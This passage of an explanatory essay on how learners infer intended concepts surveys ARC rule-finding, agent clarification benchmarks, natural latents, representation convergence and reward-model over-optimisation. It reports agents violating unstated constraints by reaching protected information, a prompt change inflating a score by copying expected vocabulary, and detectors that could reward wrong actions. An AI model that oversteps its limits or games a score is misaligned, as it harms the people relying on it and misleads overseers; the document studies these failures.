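When the models received pictures instead of digits, their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule, whereas with digits it had overstated it. Given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of the tasks but produced the correct grid on only 29%. Many of its errors came from misreading the picture, for example getting the size of the grid wrong.

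Sorting rules into categories takes judgement, and four researchers who classified the same rules independently agreed about 85% of the time. A model's stated rule might differ from the process that produced its answer, but o3's rules matched its grids in 98% of cases with digits. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, the overall share of rules in each category was stable, but each model's rule stayed in the same category on only a little over half of the tasks. The results are therefore a better guide to how often these models find unintended rules than to what a model will do on a particular puzzle.

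ARC scores have since risen a great deal. An early version of o3 scored 88% on the original ARC puzzles at its highest effort. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model. With a score that high, unintended rules can have caused few wrong answers, but the score does not show which rules produced the right ones. Beger and colleagues did not examine the rules of any newer model.

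Beger and colleagues tested the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after replacing the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". The change should make no difference to someone who understands the puzzle. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles made the model depend on the usual digits, though a drop in accuracy cannot show which rules it used.

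People choose unintended rules too, but they often choose the same ones. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 260 people up to 75 ARC puzzles, and they solved 80 to 90% of them on average. Many of those who got a puzzle wrong submitted the same wrong grid. This suggests that people share an inductive bias. That would help explain why a few demonstrations are usually enough for one person to convey a rule to another, since the person who designs a puzzle and the person who solves it tend to find the same rules natural. A model without that bias has to make up for it with knowledge of what people find natural.

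### What questions can settle

A learner that cannot choose between two concepts can ask about a case on which they disagree. In the earlier example with three attributes, the teachers' five labels left eight possible rules. The learner could identify the one they meant with three questions, asking whether the frog, the statue and the molecular smiley each count as a plus. In general, q well-chosen yes-or-no questions can separate 2^q concepts, so ten are enough for 1,024 concepts and twenty for about a million.

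To choose such questions, the learner must already have thought of the concepts they would distinguish. One question about a tank in sunshine would have exposed the army's mistake, but only a learner considering both "tank" and "cloudy" would have had a reason to ask it. If the intended concept isn't on the learner's list, ten questions will lead it to the wrong concept that best matches the answers. The teacher and learner also can't raise a case that neither has thought of. The learner still needs an inductive bias, because without one it would have to ask about every possible case.

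Language models may be good at producing a useful list of what a teacher might have meant, since they have read about many of the distinctions people make. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted. One of their examples is a person who says they like articles about tennis. That person might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve, and might or might not enjoy tennis satire. A few examples of articles they liked could easily leave all of this open.

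The interviews covered three subjects: which online articles a person would want to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a computer program should accept. The researchers chose subjects on which people differ, so that pretraining could not supply one correct answer. GPT-4 interviewed some participants by asking open-ended questions, asking yes-or-no questions, or inventing difficult cases for them to judge. Others described their preferences in writing or, for the articles only, labelled examples. Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes on one method. They then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the participants' answers.

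People's answers to GPT-4's questions were often more informative than their own descriptions or labels. People also said that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not anticipated. These new considerations complicate the idea of an intended concept, because someone who has never thought about whether a starving thief should take bread from a poor baker may have no rule for that case until asked. The question then helps to form the concept, and a differently worded question might lead the same person to a different concept.

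### When agents ask

Those participants had set aside five minutes to answer questions. In ordinary use, every question interrupts somebody, so a learner has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption. Two studies from 2026 tested this with agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running programs or editing files.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that leading models could usually do and made 285 incomplete versions by deleting one or two pieces of information from the instructions. They then ran agents on these versions with and without a way to ask questions. A language model that had seen the original instructions played the user and answered only questions about the missing information.

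Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on 100 tasks that required agents to use various software tools. With complete instructions, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on every task, partly because the researchers had chosen tasks it could do. It succeeded on 47% when information was missing, and on 78% when it could ask for that information. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts, including many unnecessary ones, and rose from 42% to 74%. Gemini 3 Flash asked in only half of its attempts and rose from 44% to 65%. Some tasks could be done without the missing information, so an agent could be right not to ask. But on a set of programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked often and improved from 69% to 91%.

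The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often an agent asked questions. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, where it also completed less of its work correctly. The model was the same in both cases, so the number of questions did not simply reflect how well it could spot missing information.

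Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared the effects of leaving out different kinds of information. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote one complete version of each, plus six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. The context includes details such as which data to use, and the constraints limit what the agent may do or look at. They tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), in a total of 20,160 runs. They judged every run against the complete version of the task, even when the agent had read a different one.

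| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents usually failed to finish. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every run that finished broke a constraint. In one scheduling task, for example, the incomplete version left out a rule against accessing certain information. Some of this is unsurprising. A careful assistant might guess that it should leave passwords alone, but other unstated rules may be impossible to guess. The test also made violations easy by including tools that could reach protected information.

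The agents rarely asked when constraints were unclear. The researchers did not answer the agents' questions, but they estimated the effect of answering them by substituting results from the complete version of the same task. By this estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, but instructions with a missing constraint look complete, and the agent notices no problem when it follows them. The concepts "do this task" and "do this task without reading private files" lead to the same finished product.

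Pu and colleagues found that agents recovered well from missing constraints when they could ask, but they used "constraint" differently, to include budgets, thresholds and filters. Somebody asked to list the "top" customers cannot easily start without deciding what "top" means, so the gap is easy to notice. They also noticed that vague wording could do more harm than no wording, because an agent that read "the file" would often confidently pick one. In *AM-Bench*, by contrast, missing information always led to less success than ambiguous information. But *AM-Bench* estimates that answers would have led to more success when the goal was missing (36.6%) than when it was ambiguous (31.6%). Ambiguous instructions give an agent something to work with, but that includes a rival concept to act on.

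Agents that did better with complete instructions were not reliably better with incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete tasks, but came fourth and fifth of the five models across the incomplete ones. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. Agents asked in 27% of the incomplete runs with one harness, and in 8% to 11% with the other three. Hibbard's two-process design would have been safer if the machine asked about doubtful cases before acting, and engineers can evidently encourage asking through the instructions and the software around a model. But an agent can't ask about a missing prohibition unless it first notices that something might be missing.

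## Whether capable learners arrive at the same categories

A learner can infer or ask which concept its teachers meant only if that concept is among the ones it considers. Some researchers think a capable enough learner will always consider it, because any capable learner ends up with roughly the categories people use. If they are right, more capability would help even when the teachers add no labels.

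### Legg's argument and the apple

Shane Legg made this case in 2008, in a comment under *Magical Categories*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that making a machine maximise happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to capture what its designers intended. But he thought that the ability to form deep, reliable abstractions was an important part of intelligence, perhaps the most important. An abstraction is a category that ignores most details and keeps those that help to explain and predict. Solomonoff's learner finds abstractions by compressing its data, and Legg thought that the layered structure of the brain's cortex did a similar job. By his preferred measure of intelligence, a machine could not be highly intelligent without such abstractions. He concluded that a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused smiling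 faces with happy people.

Another commenter added that a machine prone to this confusion would fail in many other ways long before it could fill a galaxy with objects.

Yudkowsky replied, as he had to Hibbard, that a machine can see a difference without knowing how to sort it. A superintelligence would know that the smile of somebody with burns over half their face was unusual, but not whether to count it as a plus or a minus. Deep abstractions don't settle how to sort something either, because several apply to the same object. An apple is a red thing, an organ that evolved to spread seeds, and a good that people trade. He also used Legg's point against Hibbard's plan, arguing that a machine that never confuses smiles with happiness will pursue smiles if its makers reward it for smiles.

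Legg and Yudkowsky can both be right, because Legg's claim is about which concepts a machine can represent and Yudkowsky's answer is about which one it prefers. But the apple example supports Legg's claim more than Yudkowsky acknowledged. Three candidate concepts are far fewer than the 2^(2^65536) ways to sort small black-and-white images. If an apple marked plus left only these three, a single fire engine marked minus would rule out both "red thing" and "traded good". A learner that considered only deep abstractions would therefore need very few examples to tell them apart, as long as the intended concept was one of them.

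Timing is a more serious problem for Legg's argument. A later commenter on the same essay pointed out that a machine might be clever enough to design cleverer machines before it was clever enough to understand human values. Hibbard's 2001 plan has this weakness, because the superintelligence would form its deep abstractions only after simpler machines had interpreted the labels.

### Natural latents

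John Wentworth, who defended arguments from unlimited computing power under the name johnswentworth, has tried to give Legg's idea a mathematical basis. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of mind living in the same world will come to use approximately the same concepts. He attributes this to the structure of the world, in which most details of a thing affect only what is very close to it, and a short summary contains nearly everything that matters further away. Any learner trying to predict distant things would benefit from finding that summary.

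Babies' word learning is some everyday evidence that capable learners arrive at the same categories. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from only a few examples. A few examples can't single out a concept by themselves, so babies must have largely divided the world into categories before they hear the word, and those categories must be much the same as those of the adults who use it.

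Wentworth and David Lorell define a class of concepts for which they can prove that different minds will agree. A latent variable, or latent for short, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. A latent is natural for two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once one knows the latent, the two parts are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.
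- Redundancy: one can work out the latent from either part alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant portions of gas in a closed container have the same temperature, so measuring either portion reveals it. Once we know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one portion give us practically no information about those in the other.

For example, suppose Carol tosses a bent coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000, without knowing that it lands heads 70% of the time. If the first run has 700 heads, she will expect about 700 in the second, so the runs are not independent for her. If she had known the bias from the start, the first run would not have changed her expectations about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because about 19 runs in 20 would contain between 67% and 73% heads, so either run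 alone gives a good estimate of the bias.

Other summaries of the tosses meet only one of the conditions:

| Summary | Makes the two runs independent | Recoverable from either run |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | yes | approximately |
| Which side came up more often | no | almost always |
| The complete list of tosses in the first run | yes | no |

The second row fails mediation because it leaves out too much. If Carol began by thinking every bias equally likely and knew only that the coin favoured heads, she would expect about 750 heads in the second run. Seeing 950 heads in the first run would raise her estimate to about 950. The complete list in the third row contains too much, since nobody could reconstruct it from the second run.

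### What the theorem proves

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world but may explain them with entirely different concepts. The theorem assumes that the agents agree on how to divide what they observe into the two parts, and give the same probabilities to everything they might see there. It also assumes that each agent's latents satisfy mediation, which means that they fully explain any connection between the parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent can be computed from Bob's, whatever latents he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

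In the first half of the proof, Alice's latent can be worked out from either part, so both parts contain the same information about it. Bob's latents account for everything the parts have in common, so they must contain that information too. In the second half, Bob can use the whole of either part as his latent, since either choice trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be computed from whichever he chooses only if each part determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

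The result also holds approximately, which matters because few real concepts meet the conditions exactly. If Bob's latents fail mediation by at most a bits, and each part leaves at most b bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latents leave at most a + 2b bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example where Alice's latent is the side that came up more often in Carol's first run of flips, and Bob's is the coin's bias. Alice's latent isn't fully natural, but this half of the theorem only requires it to satisfy redundancy. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the second run leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, almost all from coins that are nearly fair. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so a is zero and the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for complete uncertainty between two equally likely answers.

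This guarantee needs no labels, and it holds even for agents that have nothing in common except their predictions. Suppose the concept of a human being is natural for two parts of what a machine observes. Then any machine that makes the same predictions and explains the connection between those parts must contain the information in that concept, however strange its other ideas are.

But Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist, so the guarantee covers only some concepts. They illustrate natural latents with simple physical or statistical quantities, such as temperature and the bias of a die, and do not test whether "smile" is natural. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a related distinction between iron, a common pattern in nature that any mind could easily find, and the things people care about, which come from one species' particular history.

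The assumption that the agents make the same predictions is also demanding. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell published a counterexample in which two agents make almost identical predictions but their natural latents contain different information. A 2023 review of Wentworth's work by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner complained that his theorems did not cover the main claims of the hypothesis, that important terms lacked precise definitions, and that there were few experiments. The 2025 theorem addresses part of this criticism because its assumptions are exact. It still doesn't prove that minds will use natural latents, only that their latents will contain the information. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition, that a system with little storage will tend to keep a natural latent because it is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two parts.

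A learner that considered only natural concepts might ignore millions of absurd rules and still have to choose between "tank" and "cloudy" when shown the army's photographs. On a cloudy day, the whole scene is dim. We can infer the weather from either the left or right half of a photograph, and once we know the weather, the brightness of one half helps us little in predicting the brightness of the other. "Cloudy" therefore comes close to being a natural latent. "Tank" may be one too, with the front and rear of a tank in place of the two halves of the photograph.

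### How far machines agree with one another

Researchers have also measured whether different trained networks come to represent things in similar ways. Inside a network, each picture or sentence becomes a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. If a network treats two pictures as similar, their points are close together. To compare two networks, researchers can give them the same pictures and check whether each picture has the same neighbours in both.

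Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared how 78 vision models with different designs and training data represented images. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. The researchers then compared vision models, given only pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, given only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the items it represented as similar tended to match those the vision models represented as similar. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, a hypothesis they named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

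Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on the same representations. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves fewer options. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to find it. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and they think this tendency grows stronger with size. If all this is right, larger models and broader pretraining would leave fewer candidates for the concept a network learns.

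They also prove that certain networks converge in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one caption. These networks learn to place two events close together if they occur together more often than chance predicts. The similarity they learn is the logarithm of how many times more often the events occur together than chance predicts, plus a constant. If waves and sand occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is ln 10, or about 2.3, plus the constant. A network trained on pictures and one trained on captions find the same frequencies, so they learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, however, and Huh and colleagues say that a picture cannot easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

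The measured agreement between pictures and text was also low. The highest score was 0.16, where 1 would mean that every picture had the same neighbours in both models. The test used each picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024, so the models shared fewer than two of the ten on average, though chance would give only about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

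Some of the apparent convergence may also be due to how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated networks can seem more alike just because they are bigger. Wider networks produce longer lists of numbers, which raises chance similarity on measures that compare the overall arrangement of points. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which is higher in deeper networks because there are more pairs to try. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled pairs produced.

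Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction greatly weakened the trend in the overall arrangement. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them, and named this weaker hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle.

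Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours are the same in detail. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the score between pictures and text for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and most of the matches in their largest collections were near-copies that they had failed to remove. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead of the nearest ten pictures, the agreement between pictures and text stayed about the same at every size.

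The two kinds of model agree on broad groups, such as cars, but arrange the members of each group differently. The cars are a measured example of what Yudkowsky illustrated with an apple. Cars can sensibly be grouped by viewing angle or by make, and a learner's training influences which grouping it uses. Longer captions brought the models closer, but only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the best new models agreed less with vision models than the earlier trend predicted, and agreement seemed to level off. When it was measured by two tests closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued. Better reasoning therefore doesn't seem to bring a language model steadily closer to a vision model, although a better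 vision model might change this.

Two later papers disagree about how to interpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger's group changed two things at once, because their local measure ignored distances and their global measures did not. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. It takes the shortest set of links that connects all the points in each network, then counts the links that two networks share. This measure also rose with ability, but the rise flattened as the lengths of the shared links had to match more closely. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined a point to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly measures the same thing as the local one.

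Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. The correction for trying many layers can remove a genuine trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, and they consider global convergence an open question. They add that ten neighbours among millions are much closer together than ten among a thousand, so the fall that Koepke's group reported is at least partly the result of a stricter test. Koepke and colleagues had already said that the test becomes finer as the collection grows. But the fall was much smaller for pairs of vision models, which suggests that pictures and text do differ in fine detail.

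The evidence supports partial convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. For the labelled smiles, what networks converge to matters more than how closely they agree, because two networks could agree perfectly on every photograph of a smiling person whether they both represented "human smile" or both represented "human smile or molecular smiley". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that, without a better criterion for what a representation is about, the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking accidental correlations for genuine representation. It suggests that researchers may need to study how a model uses its representations in tasks.

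### How far machines agree with people

Agreement between machines helps the teachers only if the machines also agree with people. Two networks with similar designs, trained on similar data from the internet, could share categories that no person uses. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that think and perform like people, so AI models may become more human-like even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible.

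Some findings suggest that machines converge with people. Huh and colleagues arranged colours in a space by how often they occur near one another in pictures, and made a second arrangement from language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours, with similar colours close together. Networks' responses to pictures also partly resemble brain activity.

In vision, larger models are not reliably more human-like. In 2023 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many vision networks with people at picking which of three pictures was least like the other two. A network's training data and objective affected how well its choices matched people's much more than its size and design, which made almost no difference. Networks did well on some categories, such as food and animals, but worse on others, such as objects connected with sport or royalty.

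Muttenthaler's group made the networks considerably more human-like by learning a simple linear transformation from people's choices, which stretches or shrinks the space in some directions and leaves the network itself unchanged. The networks had therefore already learned much of what people pay attention to, but weighted it differently. A network can represent one concept but give more weight to another. For example, a network that has learned both what an object is for and what colour it is, but judges similarity mostly by colour, may also use colour to generalise from a few labelled examples.

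People group a poodle with other dogs, dogs with other animals, and animals with other living things. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision networks captured some of these levels of abstraction poorly, especially the broader ones. They trained a model to imitate human judgements of similarity, then used it to adjust existing networks. The adjusted networks matched people better at several levels and also did better on a range of other tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of picture. This gives Legg some support, since human-like abstractions made the networks more capable. But the networks had not learned those abstractions through scale alone, and needed information from people.

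More accurate networks can become less like people. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks had at first come to resemble primate vision more closely as their accuracy improved, but that this trend levelled off, and in some cases reversed, as they approached or exceeded human accuracy. One possible explanation is that the best networks use patterns in pictures that primates ignore, much as ordinary convolutional networks relied on texture where people rely on shape. If so, a network trained only for accuracy may use any feature that predicts the labels, including features its teachers have never noticed.

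Language models have an advantage over vision models in learning human categories, because people wrote their training data. English speakers use the word "smile" for a particular group of expressions, so a model that learns to use the word learns that category from them. In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models' groupings of words with categories from classic psychology experiments. The models broadly reproduced the human categories, but they only weakly captured how typical people consider each member to be, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. Some small models also matched the human categories better than much larger ones did.

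These results make Legg's claim look right for broad categories but doubtful at their edges. A modern language model has surely learned that people distinguish a person from a drawing of a smile, but this may be due to background knowledge rather than general intelligence. An equally intelligent machine that had never read anything by people might have quite different categories. The difficult cases for a teacher are also often unusual members of a familiar group, such as a molecular smiley, which would be a very untypical smile if it counts as one at all. Shani's models and Koepke's both differed from the standard of comparison on unusual members.

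### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Legg's argument also assumes that a learner needs the right abstractions to predict well. The history of astronomy offers a test of this. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits with rules that gave good predictions. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Newton's law is the deeper abstraction because it also covers the moon, the tides and falling objects.

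In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets and tested whether it had learned Newton's law. Accurate predictions would not show that it had, because Kepler's rules also produce them. So the researchers gave the trained network a small amount of new information and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned to use Newton's forces, it should have readily extended a few examples of those forces correctly to other cases.

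The network predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but showed no inductive bias towards Newton's mechanics. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of force and got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a network about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and 20 billion tokens (small units of data) for training. It says the reason for the failure was unclear.

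The result is a good counterexample to the idea that a network that predicts accurately must have learned the abstraction a scientist would choose. The experiment also measured preference more directly than the comparisons of neighbours did, because it tested how the network generalised when a few examples left the answer open. A teacher who labelled a few forces, expecting the network to learn the physicist's concept, would have made the same mistake as the army's researchers did with their tanks.

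It is weaker evidence against Legg, who was writing about superintelligence. A network trained only on orbits is a narrow system, and Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that must do well at many tasks, since a specialised one may do better with a shortcut. Vafa's group also found that models with a stronger inductive bias towards the true rules did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on those rules. So deep abstractions are useful, as Legg said, but a learner may not form them until its tasks require them. Newton's law would be more useful to a network that also had to predict tides and falling apples.

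## Cases the examples never covered

Newton's law already covers tides and falling apples, but people sometimes meet a case that their category doesn't yet cover, and they classify it according to what they care about. New cases are also a problem because a capable machine can create them, and it may look for the ones its classifier scores too highly.

### Categories that depend on values

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that "smile", as Hibbard used it, is an "unnatural category", meaning one whose border depends on many things people value. Hibbard was deciding what a superintelligence should bring about, so he excluded molecular smileys, which would be worthless to him. Someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint. The two draw the border differently only because they have different purposes, and a machine that knew the purpose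 could probably work out most of the difference.

Yudkowsky's other, harder example concerns Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who could breathe but whom the courts found to be permanently unaware. Her husband and her parents fought for years over whether to remove her feeding tube, and she died in 2005 after its removal. Yudkowsky imagined showing a machine pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether ending Schiavo's life support would be murder. Ancient Greek medicine could not keep anyone alive in that state, so nobody labelling the pictures would have had to weigh breathing against awareness. He concluded that the answer can't be inferred from the examples.

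The rules "alive if breathing" and "alive if able to be aware again" would give the same label to almost every picture. This is ordinary underdetermination. The army's researchers faced it too, but they knew that they meant tanks, while the people labelling the Greek pictures would not have known which of the two rules they meant. If told about Schiavo, they would have had to think about it, and they might have disagreed, as Americans did in 2005 despite having the medical evidence.

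The example is a fair objection to a machine that learns only from labelled pictures. But the Greeks also wrote a great deal about what makes a life worth living, and a machine that had read those writings could reason from them. It could set out the arguments on both sides, or predict how a particular person would judge the case. Background knowledge and better reasoning help with both tasks, but neither determines whose judgement the machine should follow.

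Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because they underestimate how complicated their own categories are. They haven't imagined most of the borderline cases, and they don't notice the moral reasoning they use to settle them. He thought they also assume that a use of the word they would hate must be a stupid one, a mistake he had described to Hibbard in 2006.

### Questions without an agreed answer

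In a later discussion of the essay, a reader described a man called Bob who regularly takes soma, the drug that keeps people content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bob says he is very satisfied and will live as long as anyone else, but he no longer chooses to leave his house. Is he truly happy? Another reader asked why a machine clever enough to drug everybody wouldn't also see that this isn't happiness. The reply was that people expect this only because they feel sure of the answer themselves. Yet they already disagree about whether watching football or taking ecstasy brings real happiness.

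Intelligence can help a machine find an intended answer only if there is one. Bob's case might be easy, because the teachers might have a firm view they had never mentioned, and a machine could infer it or ask about it. If they had no view yet, the machine could try to predict what they would conclude after thinking about it. But their conclusion might depend on how they were asked, as in GPT-4's interviews about stealing bread.

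Suppose half the teachers would call Bob happy however long they thought about it, and the other half would not. Then they have no shared intended concept for this case. A more intelligent machine could discover that they disagree and why, but it could not discover a shared answer, because there isn't one. The teachers would need to choose a procedure, such as voting or letting Bob decide, and that is another decision about values. Some philosophers think there is a fact about whether Bob is happy that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Even if they are right, a machine that discovered this fact would not have learned from it what its teachers meant.

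### A language model judges the molecular smiley

In 2024 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued that language models had refuted the essay. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. A reader remarked that networks trained in roughly this way now play chess, but thought the essay's main point still held. Turner disagreed. Yudkowsky had ridiculed people for expecting simple words to supply everything they wanted from a machine, and Turner thought simple words could now do this. He added that the essay relied on the vast number of possible concepts and was too pessimistic about inductive bias. He bet that a language model would judge the molecular smiley correctly, tried one, and reported that it did.

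One commenter replied that Yudkowsky would have predicted this. Training rewards a chatbot for answers that human raters score highly, so a system that wanted high scores but was too weak to take control of the scoring would give the answer people like. Others objected that this assumes language models want high scores, and Turner had already argued at length that current training doesn't produce systems that do.

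Another commenter thought the reply missed a difficulty for the essay, because "answers that human raters score highly" is also a complicated category full of human values. If such categories are so hard to convey, a model trained on ratings should have learned some rival category and gone wrong on unfamiliar questions. To predict ratings well, it must also have learned the easier category of what makes people smile. The first commenter replied that failing to work out what people would rate highly is a failure of capability, which Yudkowsky never expected of a superintelligence. He had wanted machines to use their intelligence to work out human values, and thought the hard part was getting them to pursue those values. By the end, the two suspected that they didn't disagree much.

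Turner's test is good evidence that a language model can represent a category Yudkowsky considered very hard to convey. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no training data could fully mark out the borders of a category like "good", and a model trained on text seems to get much closer than his datasets would suggest. But the molecular smiley had become a poor test by 2024. Yudkowsky's essay, which states the answer people want, had been online for 16 years, so the model had probably read the example that resolves the ambiguity. New cases of the same kind would be more informative, though a current model would probably get many of them right too.

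Turner also asked his question in words, which made clear what kind of judgement he wanted. The machine in Yudkowsky's essay had only eleven labelled items and had to find a rule that fitted them. Turner's test doesn't show which rule a language model would learn from those items alone, or whether a model that gives the right answer would act on it. It also doesn't help with the Schiavo case, since a model that has read everything about it has read both sides.

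### Selecting for a high score

There was a similar argument about human faces. Networks can generate faces that look like photographs, and some people took this as a sign that networks could learn human values just as well. Critics answered that these generators produce typical faces, whereas a machine acting on human values would look for the outcome with the highest score. When a program adjusts a picture to get the highest possible score from a face detector, the result tends to look nightmarish. A defender of the comparison replied that engineers can keep the search close to realistic pictures. One critic accepted that this works for faces but predicted that it would work badly for planning, because most good futures would look strange to people today.

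The difference between recognising and searching is easy to calculate. Suppose a smile detector never scores a real smile above 9, but one picture in 10,000 is a fake to which it gives a 10. In a test on random pictures these fakes lower its accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Now suppose that a machine uses the detector to pick the best smile from a collection:

| Pictures searched | Chance that the top-scoring picture is a fake |
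|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. A machine with more computing power can search more pictures, and one that reasons better might work out how to make the fakes directly. The detector's mistakes therefore matter more when the searching machine is more capable, although a more capable detector might make fewer of them.

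Real detectors sometimes make errors that training could reinforce. *CriticHack* (2026) tested a published program that judges from video whether a robot has completed its task. On a drawer task, the program reported success in a larger share of the runs where the robot handled the wrong object than of the runs where it succeeded. A robot rewarded whenever this program reports success could learn to handle the wrong object.

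Errors in a score do harm when they favour the cases that the search selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score which is always too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly, so searching for the highest score does no harm. It also describes a prompt change that raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected vocabulary, although the model became no more precise at its actual job of identifying defects.

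### Measuring over-optimisation

Companies train chatbots against learned scores of this kind. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Engineers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this adjustment could go before the answers got worse. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from the larger model's choices between pairs of answers.

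Their simplest method was best-of-n selection. The chatbot writes n answers, and the experimenters keep the one to which the small reward model gives the highest score. As n grows, the selected answers become less like the chatbot's usual ones. The KL divergence, a standard measure of this difference, is ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n selection. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward is

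d(a − bd)

where a describes how much selection helps at first and b how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5 and has disappeared at d = 10. Beyond that, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones, although the small reward model scores them higher than ever.

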